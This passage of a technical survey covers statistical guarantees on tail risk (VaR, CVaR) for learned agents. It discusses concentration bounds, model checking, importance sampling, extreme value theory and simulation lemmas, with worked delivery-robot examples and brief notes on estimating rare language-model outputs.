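More runs do not always narrow the interval for VaR. If the crash probability is exactly 0.01, an arbitrarily small change in it moves the VaR at α = 0.01 from 10 to 0. The interval will therefore usually run from 0 to 10, however many runs the test includes. Budde and colleagues point out that this happens wherever the distribution function is flat at the chosen level. The CVaR interval does shrink with more runs, because CVaR changes gradually with the probabilities.

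Variance needs no tail level. For two independent runs with returns X and Y, the expected value of (X − Y)²/2 is the variance. The examiner can pair up the runs and apply Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities. If the returns span a range R, the true variance exceeds the estimate from n paired-up runs by at most (R²/2) · √(ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ. For returns between 0 and 10 and δ = 0.05, an error of 1 takes about 7,500 runs. The number of runs needed for a given error grows with the fourth power of the range, so doubling the range multiplies it by sixteen.

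### Bounds made for CVaR

Brown published a bound in 2007 that uses the greater precision in the tail. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, restate it for costs. For returns with range R, it reads

CVaR_α(X) ≥ Ĉ_α − R · √( 5 ln(3/δ) / (α n) ),

with probability at least 1 − δ, where Ĉ_α is the CVaR of the recorded runs. The tail level appears under the square root, so the number of runs for a given error grows with 1/α.

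DKW also leads to a bound on the error in CVaR. In the threshold formula for CVaR, the expected shortfall below b equals the area under F up to b. An error of Δ in F changes that area by at most ΔR, and the formula then divides by α, so the CVaR of the recorded runs is within ΔR/α of the true one. To keep the CVaR error within a tenth of the range at α = 0.01, Δ must be 0.001, which takes 1.84 million runs, compared with about 205,000 for Brown's bound. This is partly because Brown's figure covers only the pessimistic side. A one-sided DKW bound needs about 1.5 million runs.

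| Tail level α | Percentile test with no failures | DKW limit on CVaR stops being trivial | CVaR error of a tenth of the range, Brown | Same error, DKW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 740 | 41,000 | 74,000 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 18,400 | 205,000 | 1.84 million |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 1.84 million | 2.05 million | 184 million |

Brown's large constants cancel its advantage when the tail is wide, and in a one-sided comparison DKW needs fewer runs once α is above about 0.07. Brown's pessimistic bound also assumes a continuous distribution, so it doesn't cover a robot whose only returns are 0 and 10. Adding a random number between 0 and 0.01 to every return fixes this and changes the CVaR by at most 0.01.

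*Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2019) derives bounds that do not assume a continuous distribution. Rewritten for returns, its pessimistic bound is the DKW lower limit above, with the one-sided half-width s = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) in place of Δ. It is therefore also trivial below about 600, 15,000 and 1.5 million runs for the three tail levels in the table.

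These bounds are always tighter than Brown's only on the optimistic side, though Pariente and Indelman describe them as tighter. Thomas (2020) notes in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*, a correction to the original paper, that neither bound is always better on the side that matters for safety, because one interval scales with 1/α and the other with 1/√α. The newer bound has an advantage that isn't visible in the table. It subtracts s/α times the distance between L and the returns near the quantile, so it doesn't depend on the best possible return. If one customer in a million tips the robot 1,000, Brown's correction grows a hundredfold and the newer one stays the same. In their experiments, Thomas and Learned-Miller found their bound significantly tighter in most cases.

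Any method that relies only on ordinary runs needs a minimum number of them. At α = 0.01, a disaster with probability 0.001 can lower the CVaR by a tenth of the range, and it takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. The gap between 3,000 and 205,000 suggests that better bounds could greatly reduce the number of runs needed in favourable cases. Going below 3,000 requires a different sampling method, such as rare-event methods that deliberately make failures more frequent.

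### Statistical model checking with 17 billion states

According to Budde and colleagues, SMC handled only means until 2025, counting a probability as the mean of a yes-or-no outcome. They added quantiles and CVaR to the SMC tool MODES and tested it on three models from a public benchmark collection. The largest, a coupon-collecting problem where the quantity measured is the number of draws, has 17 billion states. The tool produced quantile and CVaR estimates, with intervals, at a tail level of 0.3.

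| Quantity | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.11, at least 10.08 | 12.90, at least 11.82 |
| VaR | 10, between 9 and 11 | 10, between 10 and 11 |
| CVaR | 8.90, between 4.56 and 10.14 | 8.71, between 7.28 and 9.21 |

The intervals are useful, but 0.3 is a very mild tail level. With 1,000 runs, the half-width of the band is 0.043, so the same data would give a lower limit of 0 on the CVaR at α = 0.01. At α = 0.05, the lower limit would be about a seventh of the average over the few most extreme runs. The tail in the table also contains the runs with the fewest draws. Anyone who wants to limit the number of draws would care about the runs with the most draws instead. Because the number of draws has no upper limit, DKW gives no finite upper bound on the CVaR for that tail or on the mean.

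The error analysis published by Budde and colleagues contains a mistake that matters for planning. It bounds the distance between the true CVaR and its limit by 2TΔ, where T is a value that returns in the tail do not exceed, but the area argument above gives 2TΔ/α. The software appears to divide by α correctly. For a leader-election protocol, 100 runs gave a CVaR of 1.00 at α = 0.3, with a lower limit of 0.55. With Δ = 0.136 and L = 0, the formula for the lower limit gives (0.3 − 0.136)/0.3 = 0.55. Without the division by α, the limit would have been 0.86. The interval still shrinks to zero as n grows, so their main conclusion holds. But using the printed expression at α = 0.01 would underestimate the error bound by a factor of 100 and the required runs by a factor of 10,000.

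For the third model, which describes an embedded system, the tool could not produce a CVaR interval because it failed to find a lower bound on the reward in the model's description. The VaR interval did not need this bound.

The number of states does not affect the guarantee, even though a hundred runs can reach only a minute part of 17 billion states, because the interval concerns the probability of an outcome, whatever path leads to it. The count of failures has the same binomial distribution whether it comes from a three-state model or from a car in traffic. If 299 runs pass without a failure, there may still be billions of unvisited states from which the agent would fail, but the test limits the combined probability of reaching a failure through any of them to 1 per cent.

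Size does matter indirectly. Longer runs take more time and usually lower the worst possible return, L. If the agent can lose 5 per step for 200 steps, L is −1,000. The examiner also has to know when a run is over. In the 2024 paper, Budde and colleagues explain that statistical methods need structural information, such as a minimum transition probability, and memory for the visited states to recognise when a run is trapped with no way to its goal. Model-based SMC, which learns the transition probabilities, needs memory that grows with the square of the number of states.

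### Tests of neural-network controllers

In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022), Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues computed VaR and CVaR from runs of learned agents, three years before the MODES extension. The claim that SMC handled only means is therefore best read as being about SMC tools. They score each run by its robustness, which is the smallest margin by which the run met a requirement or, if it broke the requirement, the amount by which it did so. For a small autonomous racing car in a hallway, the score is the car's smallest distance from a wall minus the required clearance. This score can serve as the return, since higher is better for both.

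Cleaveland and colleagues trained six neural networks by reinforcement learning to steer the car around a right-angled corner. Each network received distances along 21 laser beams. The training simulator gave accurate distances with a little noise. Two other simulators imitated beams reflecting off shiny surfaces, as happens with real sensors: one dropped five random beams in each run, and the other used a generative network trained on recordings from a real car. They simulated 50,000 runs for every combination of network and simulator. They report these CVaR values at α = 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, given here as margins in metres.

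| Controller | Training simulator | Dropped beams | Learned sensor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.080 | −0.152 | −0.167 |
| 2 | 0.044 | −0.126 | −0.121 |
| 3 | 0.030 | −0.201 | −0.184 |
| 4 | 0.079 | −0.106 | −0.152 |
| 5 | 0.056 | −0.095 | −0.106 |
| 6 | 0.044 | −0.078 | −0.103 |

All six controllers kept a positive tail margin in the training simulator, but none did with either of the other sensor models. Controller 1 was the safest in training but the second worst with both other sensor models. The sampling error is small with 50,000 runs, so the reversal comes from the change of sensor model. The guarantee from the training simulator, though very precise, was therefore a poor guide to which controller to choose.

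The second experiment tested four controllers that steer an underwater vehicle along a pipeline. If the vehicle strays from the right distance for its sonar, it must return within a set time. Each controller ran 5,000 times on a simplified model and 300 times on a detailed physics simulator. The simplified model was more informative here, because the two controllers with the best margins on it were also the best on the physics simulator. On the physics simulator at α = 0.1, one of the other two controllers had a VaR of 6.0 and a CVaR of −8.8, so it would pass a percentile specification but fail a CVaR one.

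Some of the printed formulas do not support these figures. The CVaR formula swaps the tail level with its complement, so taken literally it would average over the worst 90 per cent of runs. The reported CVaRs are all worse than the corresponding VaRs, which suggests that the mistake is only in the text. The VaR formula is a DKW bound that holds for every sample size at once, which makes its band wider. At 300 runs its half-width is 0.16, larger than the tail level of 0.1, so it gives no finite limit. The finite VaRs for the physics simulator therefore cannot come from that formula as printed. An ordinary one-sided DKW bound, with a half-width of 0.07, would have given a finite limit.

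Cleaveland and colleagues also prove a bound that carries a result from one system to another. If paired runs of the two systems never differ by more than a distance D, the CVaR of the margin differs by at most D. A refined version replaces D by the CVaR of the differences. For the car with the learned sensor model, it guarantees tail margins between −1.6 and −2.5 metres, where direct simulation gave −0.10 to −0.18. The guarantee is sound but almost uninformative in a hallway. As they acknowledge, the refined version also needs runs of the second system, which one could use to measure its risk directly.

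### Choosing and testing on the same runs

All these intervals assume that the examiner fixed the policy before drawing the test runs. Suppose a developer has 100 policies that all crash in 3 per cent of deliveries, and tests each of them for a crash rate of at most 2 per cent with 149 runs. Each policy has a 1.1 per cent chance of completing its runs without a crash. The chance that at least one of them does is 66 per cent, and the developer will deploy that one. Its Clopper-Pearson interval is wrong because the developer chose the policy for its test results.

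One fix is to divide δ by the number of candidates, so that all 100 intervals hold together with 95 per cent confidence. This raises the requirement from 149 to 377 failure-free runs per policy, a modest increase because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) gives an error bound for iterated CVaR when an agent picks the best action from simulated outcomes, and the number of actions also appears inside a logarithm in that bound. The other fix is to choose the policy on one set of runs and test only the winner on a fresh set, which takes 149 new runs.

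Cleaveland and colleagues use the same runs to rank their controllers and to report the risk of the best one. This does little harm for the car, because dividing δ among six controllers increases the one-sided DKW half-width from 0.0055 to 0.0069, which is small compared with a tail level of 0.1.

Training is a much more severe form of selection because the candidates are all the possible settings of a network's weights, which are too many to divide δ among without further theory. If a robot trains on 1,000 recorded street layouts, it may learn to cross those streets and crash everywhere else. It would pass all 1,000 training runs, and the Clopper-Pearson formula would give an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on its failure rate. Fresh runs avoid the problem completely, however large the network is and however it was trained.

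Even with fresh runs, the guarantee fails if an examiner keeps sampling until the interval looks good enough. Budde and colleagues warn in both papers that the decision to stop then depends on the same random errors that the interval is supposed to cover. Their 2025 paper instead fixes a sequence of checkpoints, with n · i² runs in total by the i-th checkpoint and an allowed error probability of δ/2^i there. These probabilities add up to δ, and the runs accumulate fast enough for the band to keep shrinking. If n is 1,000, the half-width at the fifth checkpoint is 0.012 after 25,000 runs, compared with 0.0086 for a test planned with 25,000 runs from the start.

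The same accounting applies to a developer who retrains after every failed test and tests again with fresh runs. If each new policy falls just short of the specification, ten attempts at 95 per cent confidence have a 40 per cent chance of certifying one of the policies. Halving the allowed chance of wrong certification at every attempt keeps the total at 5 per cent, but the tenth attempt then needs 492 failure-free deliveries instead of 149.

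## How can failures too rare for ordinary testing be estimated?

An examiner needs about 3 million runs without a failure to show by ordinary testing that a failure has a probability below one in a million. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) points out that rarity hinders simulation but not exhaustive model checking, which can be used when the model is fully listed. Without such a model, an examiner can make failures more frequent in simulation and correct for the change, search for failures directly, or extrapolate from milder outcomes, but each approach relies on an assumption in place of the missing runs.

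### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws runs from an altered distribution Q, under which failures are more common than under the real distribution P. A weight then corrects for the change. The estimated failure probability is

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ wᵢ · cᵢ, with wᵢ = P(run i)/Q(run i),

where cᵢ is 1 if run i failed and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average as long as every failing run that is possible under P is also possible under Q.

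Suppose the delivery robot injures somebody exactly when the street is icy and a pedestrian steps out. These events are independent, and each has a probability of 1/1,000, so an injury has a probability of one in a million. In the simulator, the examiner raises both probabilities to one half. On average, a quarter of the runs then fail. Each failure is given a weight of (0.001/0.5)², or 4 in a million, so the estimate still averages one in a million. With 1,000 runs, its standard error is about 5.5 per cent of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need about 333 million runs for the same precision.

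The same weights work for the other tail specifications. For CVaR, the examiner replaces the expected shortfall in the threshold formula with the weighted average of (b − Xᵢ)⁺.

To compute the weights, the examiner must know how much more or less likely Q makes each run. If Q changes only the policy, the environment's probabilities cancel, so the examiner doesn't need to know them. The weight is then the product, over all steps, of the ratio between the two policies' action probabilities. But this product can grow quickly. A ratio of only 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of nearly 14,000.

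### How a bad sampling distribution hides failures

Suppose a battery fault also causes injuries, with a probability of 9 in a million, and the examiner has overlooked it. The true probability of injury is then 10 in a million. The simulator still produces battery faults at their natural rate, so 1,000 runs have a 99 per cent chance of containing none. In that case the examiner reports about one in a million, a tenth of the true probability, with an apparent standard error of 5.5 per cent.

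The estimate is still correct on average, but only because rare, very large overestimates offset the usual underestimates. In about one test in 440, a battery fault occurs in a run with neither ice nor a pedestrian. That run has a weight of 4, which raises the estimate to about 0.004, roughly 400 times too high.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage and separate it from the scarcity of failures:

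Var(p̂)/p² = (1/n) · [ (1 − r)/r + D/r ].

Here p is the true failure probability, r is the probability of failure under Q, and D (a chi-square divergence) measures how differently P and Q divide their probability among the failing runs. In the first example r is 1/4 and D is 0. With the battery fault, D is so large that the true standard error is 19 times the failure probability. The sample doesn't show this, because Q rarely produces the runs that contribute most to D. Making the variance finite doesn't guarantee stable estimates for a fixed number of samples, as Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) caution in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, where they impose this condition.

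A valid confidence bound is possible if the weights have a known limit. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) derives a PAC bound by limiting the weights with a "defensive mixture", which draws some runs from P. If a tenth of the runs come from P, no weight can exceed 10.

However, the bound can require many runs. In the robot example no weight exceeds 4, so an overlooked cause with probability m has a probability of at least m/4 in the simulator. Ruling it out with 95 per cent confidence takes about 12/m runs, four times as many as ordinary testing. With 1,000 runs, the examiner could not certify a failure probability below 1.2 per cent. But if a separate proof shows that injuries require both ice and a pedestrian, every failing run has the same weight, and 250 failures in 1,000 runs give an upper limit of about 1.1 in a million. Most of the reduction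 in runs therefore comes from knowing where failures cannot occur. Without that knowledge, importance sampling usually gives only an estimate.

### Importance splitting

Importance splitting leaves the probabilities unchanged and divides the path to failure into levels, such as coming within 5, 3 and 1 metres of a pedestrian. The examiner saves the state of every simulation that reaches the first level, starts new simulations from the saved states, and repeats this at each level. The estimated failure probability is the product of the fractions of runs that advance at each level. If there are six levels and a tenth of the runs advance at each, the product is one in a million. With 1,000 runs per level, the estimate takes 6,000 runs and, under ideal conditions, has a standard error of about 23 per cent.

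Importance splitting needs a simulator that can restart from saved states and an importance function that ranks states by how likely they are to lead to failure. According to *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025), some earlier methods for constructing this function automatically are ineffective when failures are rare because they depend on unlikely timing.

*Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015) notes that splitting, unlike importance sampling, has useful confidence intervals. But these intervals are reliable only if the saved states are representative. If one in 10,000 arrivals at the first level has the faulty battery that causes most injuries, the 100 saved arrivals will almost certainly not include it, and neither will the later levels that start from them.

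### Learning where an agent fails

Developers may not know in advance which situations are dangerous for a learned agent. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a second network to predict the probability f(x) that the agent fails from a starting condition x. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide training data, so they used failures from earlier in its training, when it failed more often, and assumed that the finished agent fails in similar ways.

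To find a failure, they drew many starting conditions, ran the agent from the one the predictor rated riskiest, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure probability, they accepted each randomly drawn starting condition x with probability √f(x), where f(x) is the predicted risk, and reweighted the results. If f is accurate, using √f rather than f minimises the variance of the estimate, because the outcome remains random even when the starting condition is fixed. A predictor that overstates every risk tenfold works equally well, because only the relative sizes of its predictions matter.

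They tested this on a simulated racing car, where hitting a wall counted as a failure, and on a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing.

| Episodes needed | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| First failure, random testing (median agent) | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| First failure, guided search (median agent) | 5 | 33 |
| Estimate within a factor of 3, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Estimate within a factor of 3, guided sampling | 750 | 15,000 |

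The humanoid agent had trained for just under 300,000 episodes. A random test of that length would find fewer than three failures on average, with about a 6.5 per cent chance of finding none. In another experiment, random testing found no failures in 36 of 50 humanoid agents and so could not rank them.

The figures in the last two rows are the numbers of episodes at which 95 per cent of repeated estimates fell within a factor of 3 of the true value. Uesato and colleagues knew the true values from running 5 million ordinary episodes for the car and 20 million for the humanoid. Someone with a single estimate and no such reference has no confidence bound. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method will often underestimate the risk if the predictor rates some dangerous conditions as safe.

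### What a failure search can prove

A search for failures selects situations in which the agent is likely to fail, so the share of search runs that fail does not measure how often the agent fails in ordinary operation. The humanoid fell about once in 33 episodes under the guided search, but about once in 110,000 in ordinary operation. If dangerous starting positions had been a thousand times rarer, a search that started from the same positions would still have made the humanoid fall just as often.

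The guarantee "at least 5 with probability 0.98" allows some failures, so a single failure doesn't refute it, though it would refute "the agent never fails". If the examiner can compute the probability of each failing run the search finds, the sum over different runs is a lower bound on the failure probability. An upper bound would need information about all the runs the search did not try.

A search that finds no failures is not evidence of safety either. Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler search, which reran the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. It found no failures for one humanoid agent, although the agent still fell when started from other positions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that a search can find behaviours too rare to matter in practice and can also miss common ones by looking in the wrong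 place.

### Newer work on learned policies

Researchers have since applied the approach to robots and language models. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses importance sampling for a robot policy that fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs. At that rate, observing 100 failures would take about 280,000 ordinary runs.

An examiner can compute the weights for a language model because it produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time and gives the exact probability of each token. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made harmful answers more likely by adding a vector to the model's internal activations. Their estimates matched those of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500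 samples.

These comparisons leave out every question for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so they don't test the smallest estimates. For one question to the model Phi-4, the estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹², which could equally result from under-coverage or from a safe model. Rewording the question raised the estimate to 0.0015. Angell and colleagues also mix in the original model at every token, which keeps the weights finite. But if the original model contributes a tenth of the mixture, the limit on the weight of a 100-token answer is 10¹⁰⁰, far too high for a useful confidence bound.

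Yang and colleagues alter the model's weights instead, training it to produce the failure often without straying too far from the original model. They tested the method on more than 300 events with independent reference values, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million, the estimates for a small model (GPT-2) used only 128 samples each after training. On average, 95 per cent of the repeated estimates for an event fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth. That is impressive for such rare events, but Yang and colleagues state that they cannot certify from the observed sample weights that the altered model covers the failures they have not observed.

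### Extrapolating beyond the data

Extreme value theory needs no artificial failures. It uses the fact that, under mild conditions, the tails of very different distributions have approximately the same form. Let Y = −X be the loss of a run, and u a high threshold. For y > 0,

P(Y > u + y) ≈ P(Y > u) · (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

In the generalised Pareto distribution, the scale σ sets how quickly the tail falls, and the shape ξ sets how heavy it is. A shape of 0 gives an exponential tail, e^(−y/σ), where y is the amount by which a loss exceeds the threshold. A positive shape gives a heavier tail, and a negative shape puts a maximum on losses. The examiner estimates σ and ξ from the runs above the threshold, then uses the fitted distribution to estimate the probability of losses that no run has reached.

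Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs lose more than 20, and their average excess over 20 is 5. The examiner wants the probability of a loss above 60. All three fits in the table have the same average excess.

| Shape ξ | Scale σ | Estimated probability of a loss above 60 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 6 | 0 |
| 0 | 5 | 3.4 in a million |
| 0.2 | 4 | 41 in a million |

With 100 runs above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so a best fit of ξ = 0 is roughly compatible with every row of the table. ξ has a similar effect on CVaR. If v is the estimated VaR of the loss, the average loss beyond v is v + (σ + ξ(v − u))/(1 − ξ), which grows without bound as ξ approaches 1.

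Lowering the threshold provides more data, but the formula may not describe the tail accurately at a lower threshold, as *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) notes. *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025) suggests that using the top 1 per cent of the data is often reasonable. The theorem behind the formula holds in the limit as the threshold rises and gives no error bound for any particular threshold. Any confidence interval from the fit therefore assumes that the formula holds, even where there are no data. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) describes a crash probability calculated from a fitted extreme value distribution as an upper bound, but without further assumptions it is only an estimate.

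The method also needs a quantity that worsens gradually before a failure. If the fast route returns 10 or 0, a record without crashes contains only 10s, and there is no tail to fit. The examiner could measure the distance to pedestrians instead. However, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) reports that estimates of the collision probability in road traffic studies depended heavily on which measure of danger the researchers used.

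### Forecasting rare language-model behaviour

Jones and colleagues applied extreme value theory to the questions that users ask a language model. Each question has a probability p of producing a given harmful answer, even if no sample has yet produced one. They converted p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). For the ten highest scores, they plotted the logarithm of the fraction of questions above each score against the score itself, and fitted a straight line. Extending the line gives the score that one question in n will exceed, which is a VaR over questions at α = 1/n.

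The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 questions to predict results for sets of 10,000 to 90,000, covering 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The average error for the riskiest question was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a log-normal fit to all the scores. The forecast was within a factor of 10 in 72 per cent of cases and too low in 34 per cent. Most of these tests used the probability of one specific sentence, which was often tiny. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key term, the error was a factor of about 1.5.

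These results are useful for planning, but they are estimates without confidence bounds. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. They expect the method to extend to billions of questions, but they tested it over less than three orders of magnitude and drew both sets of questions from the same distribution.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that the forecast did less well on real user prompts marked as toxic. It underestimated the highest probability of an offensive first word for all eleven language models they tested. The forecast assumes that the tail stays straight beyond the data and that the test set includes the kinds of task that cause the worst failures, and they note that both assumptions can fail.

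Schwarzer and Niekum built a case that violates the second assumption, using a learned agent on a grid where about 0.15 per cent of layouts contained many traps. A test set of 96 layouts has an 87 per cent chance of containing none of these, while a deployment on 1,920 layouts would meet about three. A line fitted to the ordinary layouts cannot predict results on the layouts with many traps. They therefore retrained the agent to make the forecast more accurate, which reduced the squared error by a factor of 14 and also made the worst result less severe. But the retraining required sets of tasks as large as the deployment being forecast, including the rare layouts.

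## Why do small model errors cause large errors in the tail?

The algorithms for small known models can also run on an estimated model. An examiner counts how often each action led to each next state, treats these frequencies as the true transition probabilities, and computes the CVaR of a policy exactly. This proves the policy's CVaR in the estimated model. Whether the result is close to the real agent's CVaR depends on how much errors in the estimated probabilities change it, and such errors can change the tail far more than the mean.

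Suppose the learned model gives the fast route a crash probability of 0.005 instead of the true 0.01. The mean return rises only from 9.9 to 9.95, but the CVaR at α = 0.05 rises from 8 to 9, so the examiner wrongly passes the specification "CVaR at least 8.5". In 200 trial deliveries the robot crashes twice on average, but there is a 40 per cent chance that it crashes at most once, which gives an estimate of 0.005 or lower. Even after 5,000 trials, the examiner has about a 3 per cent chance of wrongly passing the robot.

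The last column of the table gives the largest error possible when a model misplaces 0.005 of the probability and returns lie between 0 and 10.

| Quantity | True value | Learned model | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.9 | 9.95 | 0.05 |
| Probability of at least 5 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Variance | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| CVaR at α = 0.05 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| CVaR at α = 0.01 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
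| VaR at α = 0.0075 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

### A simulation lemma for CVaR

Simulation lemmas limit how much model errors can change an agent's value. They measure the error in a transition by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states the standard version for the mean of a discounted return. If the rewards are exact and no transition has an error above d, the mean is off by at most γ · d · V_max/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and V_max is the highest possible return. The factor 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of the number of steps. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites work by Lobel and Parr showing that this dependence on the number of steps is tight, so a better proof could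 not remove it.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, prove a version for CVaR. For a fixed policy and runs of H steps,

| CVaR_α(model) − CVaR_α(environment) | ≤ (R/α) · Σ E[ d(s_t, a_t) ],

where R is the range of the returns, d(s, a) is the total variation distance between the model's and the environment's distributions of the next state, and the sum runs over the H steps. With α = 1 the CVaR is the mean, and the factor 1/α disappears.

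The proof starts from the threshold formula. For a fixed threshold b in the range of returns, the shortfall of a run lies between 0 and R. The proof considers runs that follow the environment for the first few steps and the model afterwards. Moving the switch one step later changes a single transition, so the expected shortfall changes by at most R times the error of that transition, averaged over the situations the policy reaches at that step. After H such moves, the whole run follows the environment, and the expected shortfall has changed by at most R times the summed error. The threshold formula divides the expected shortfall by α, so its value changes by at most R/α times the summed error. This bound is the same for every b, so it also holds for the maximum over b.

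With a range of 1, runs of 100 steps and an error of 0.0001 per step, the summed error is 0.01. The mean is therefore off by at most 0.01, but the CVaR may be off by up to 0.2 at α = 0.05 and by up to 1, the whole range, at α = 0.01. To keep the CVaR error to at most 0.05 when α = 0.05, the model would need an error of at most 0.000025 per step.

These limits can nearly be reached. Suppose an agent earns 1 if it survives all 100 steps and 0 if it is destroyed, and the model omits a 0.0001 chance of destruction at each step. About 1 per cent of real runs end in destruction, so the true mean is 0.99 and the true CVaR at α = 0.05 is 0.80. Under the model, both equal 1.

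Ni and Lai give a one-step example in which the error reaches the limit. The return is 0 with probability p ≤ α and 1 otherwise. The CVaR is 1 − p/α, so a model that underestimates p by ε overestimates the CVaR by exactly ε/α. The delivery robot is the same example with returns ten times as large.

*RAMAC* (2025), which proposes a method for learning from recorded data, derives the factor 1/α in another way that makes its origin easier to see. If two distributions have a total variation distance of d, we can pair their runs so that only a fraction d of the pairs differ. In the worst case, all these pairs fall in the tail. The tail contains only a fraction α of the runs, so the differing pairs make up d/α of it, and each can change the return by up to R. *RAMAC* applies this to the difference between a learned policy and the policy that produced the data. The factor therefore also applies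 when an agent executes a policy slightly different from the verified one.

Other errors do less damage. If the model confuses returns of 20 and 30 on good runs, the CVaR does not change. Errors in the size of rewards also matter less than errors in probabilities. If the model's return is within c of the true return on every run, its CVaR is within c of the true CVaR, whatever α is. The lemma also weights each error by how often the policy encounters it. If the policy reaches a junction in one run out of a thousand, even a completely wrong model of what happens there adds at most 2 per cent of the range to the CVaR error at α = 0.05.

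A model can also predict the mean exactly while getting the tail badly wrong. If it replaces the fast route with a certain return of 9.9, its mean is correct, but its CVaR is 9.9 instead of 8. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand, 2023) proves that a way of learning models that suffices for planning optimally on the mean does not suffice for planning on risk. A model's record of predicting averages accurately is therefore no evidence that its tail is right.

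### When two return distributions are close

Pariente and Indelman work directly with the distribution of the return. They want to replace an expensive planning model by a cheaper one without losing track of the CVaR. Let X be the return in the real environment and Y the return in the model, and suppose their distribution functions differ by at most ε at every value. If ε is smaller than α, then, rewritten from costs to returns,

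CVaR_α(X) ≥ (ε/α) · L + (1 − ε/α) · CVaR_{α−ε}(Y),

where L is the worst possible return. This is the DKW lower limit for test runs, with the error of the model in place of the sampling error. For the robot, the learned model has ε = 0.005 and a CVaR of 8.89 at α − ε = 0.045. With L = 0, the lower limit is 0.9 · 8.89 = 8, which is the true CVaR.

As with test runs, the limit is trivial once ε reaches α, so a model that misplaces 1 per cent of the probability cannot support any guarantee about the worst 1 per cent of runs.

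Simulating more runs in the model does not reduce the error caused by the model itself. Pariente and Indelman show that when an examiner estimates the CVaR from n simulated runs, the model error and the sampling error add up to ε + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). The second term shrinks toward zero as n grows, but ε stays the same. An estimate from ten million simulated runs may therefore look much more certain than it is.

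Like the DKW limit, this limit does not depend on the best possible return, so a rare large tip barely changes it. The simulation lemma's error bound, by contrast, grows with the full range of returns.

The two approaches overlap in how they obtain ε. Pariente and Indelman show that the summed transition error, averaged over the states that the policy visits in the model, is a valid ε. Their definition of total variation distance leaves out the usual factor of ½, which doubles the result. Half their value is enough, because the guarantee depends only on how much the probability of a single event, "the return is at most x", differs between the two models. The difference matters for long runs. With an error of 0.0001 per step and α = 0.05, the guarantee vanishes after 500 steps under the usual definition and after 250 under theirs.

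A single ε for all returns also makes the bound in the tail looser than necessary if the model is more accurate there than in the middle. Pariente and Indelman let the error limit g(x) vary with the return x, but leave the choice of g to future work.

### Percentiles can jump

For a percentile specification, the effect of a model error depends on which number the examiner reports. If the true and modelled distribution functions differ by at most ε, the probability of reaching a given value, P(X ≥ v), also differs by at most ε, with no factor of 1/α. An examiner who knows that ε is at most 0.01 can therefore certify "at least 5 with probability 0.98" if the model gives a probability of 0.99. The tail level still matters because it limits how large ε can be. With the same ε, the examiner could not certify a probability of 0.999, because the model would have to give a probability above 1.

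The value-at-risk (VaR) is much less stable than the CVaR. Suppose the true crash probability is 0.0101 and the model puts it at 0.0099. At α = 0.01, crashes fill the whole tail in reality but slightly less than all of it in the model, so the true VaR is 0 and the model's VaR is 10. The CVaR at the same level is 0 in reality and 0.1 in the model, and the means differ by only 0.002.

The same jump keeps the VaR interval wide in test runs when the distribution function is flat at the level α. Budde and colleagues describe the jump as a fundamental property of quantiles. It disappears if the returns are spread continuously around the quantile, but the VaR can still move a long way if few runs fall there.

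As with test runs, an examiner can report a range, from the model's VaR at α − ε to its VaR at α + ε. When these two values are far apart, the cumulative distribution has a flat stretch near α, and a slightly different α would give a more stable requirement.

### Variance has no factor 1/α

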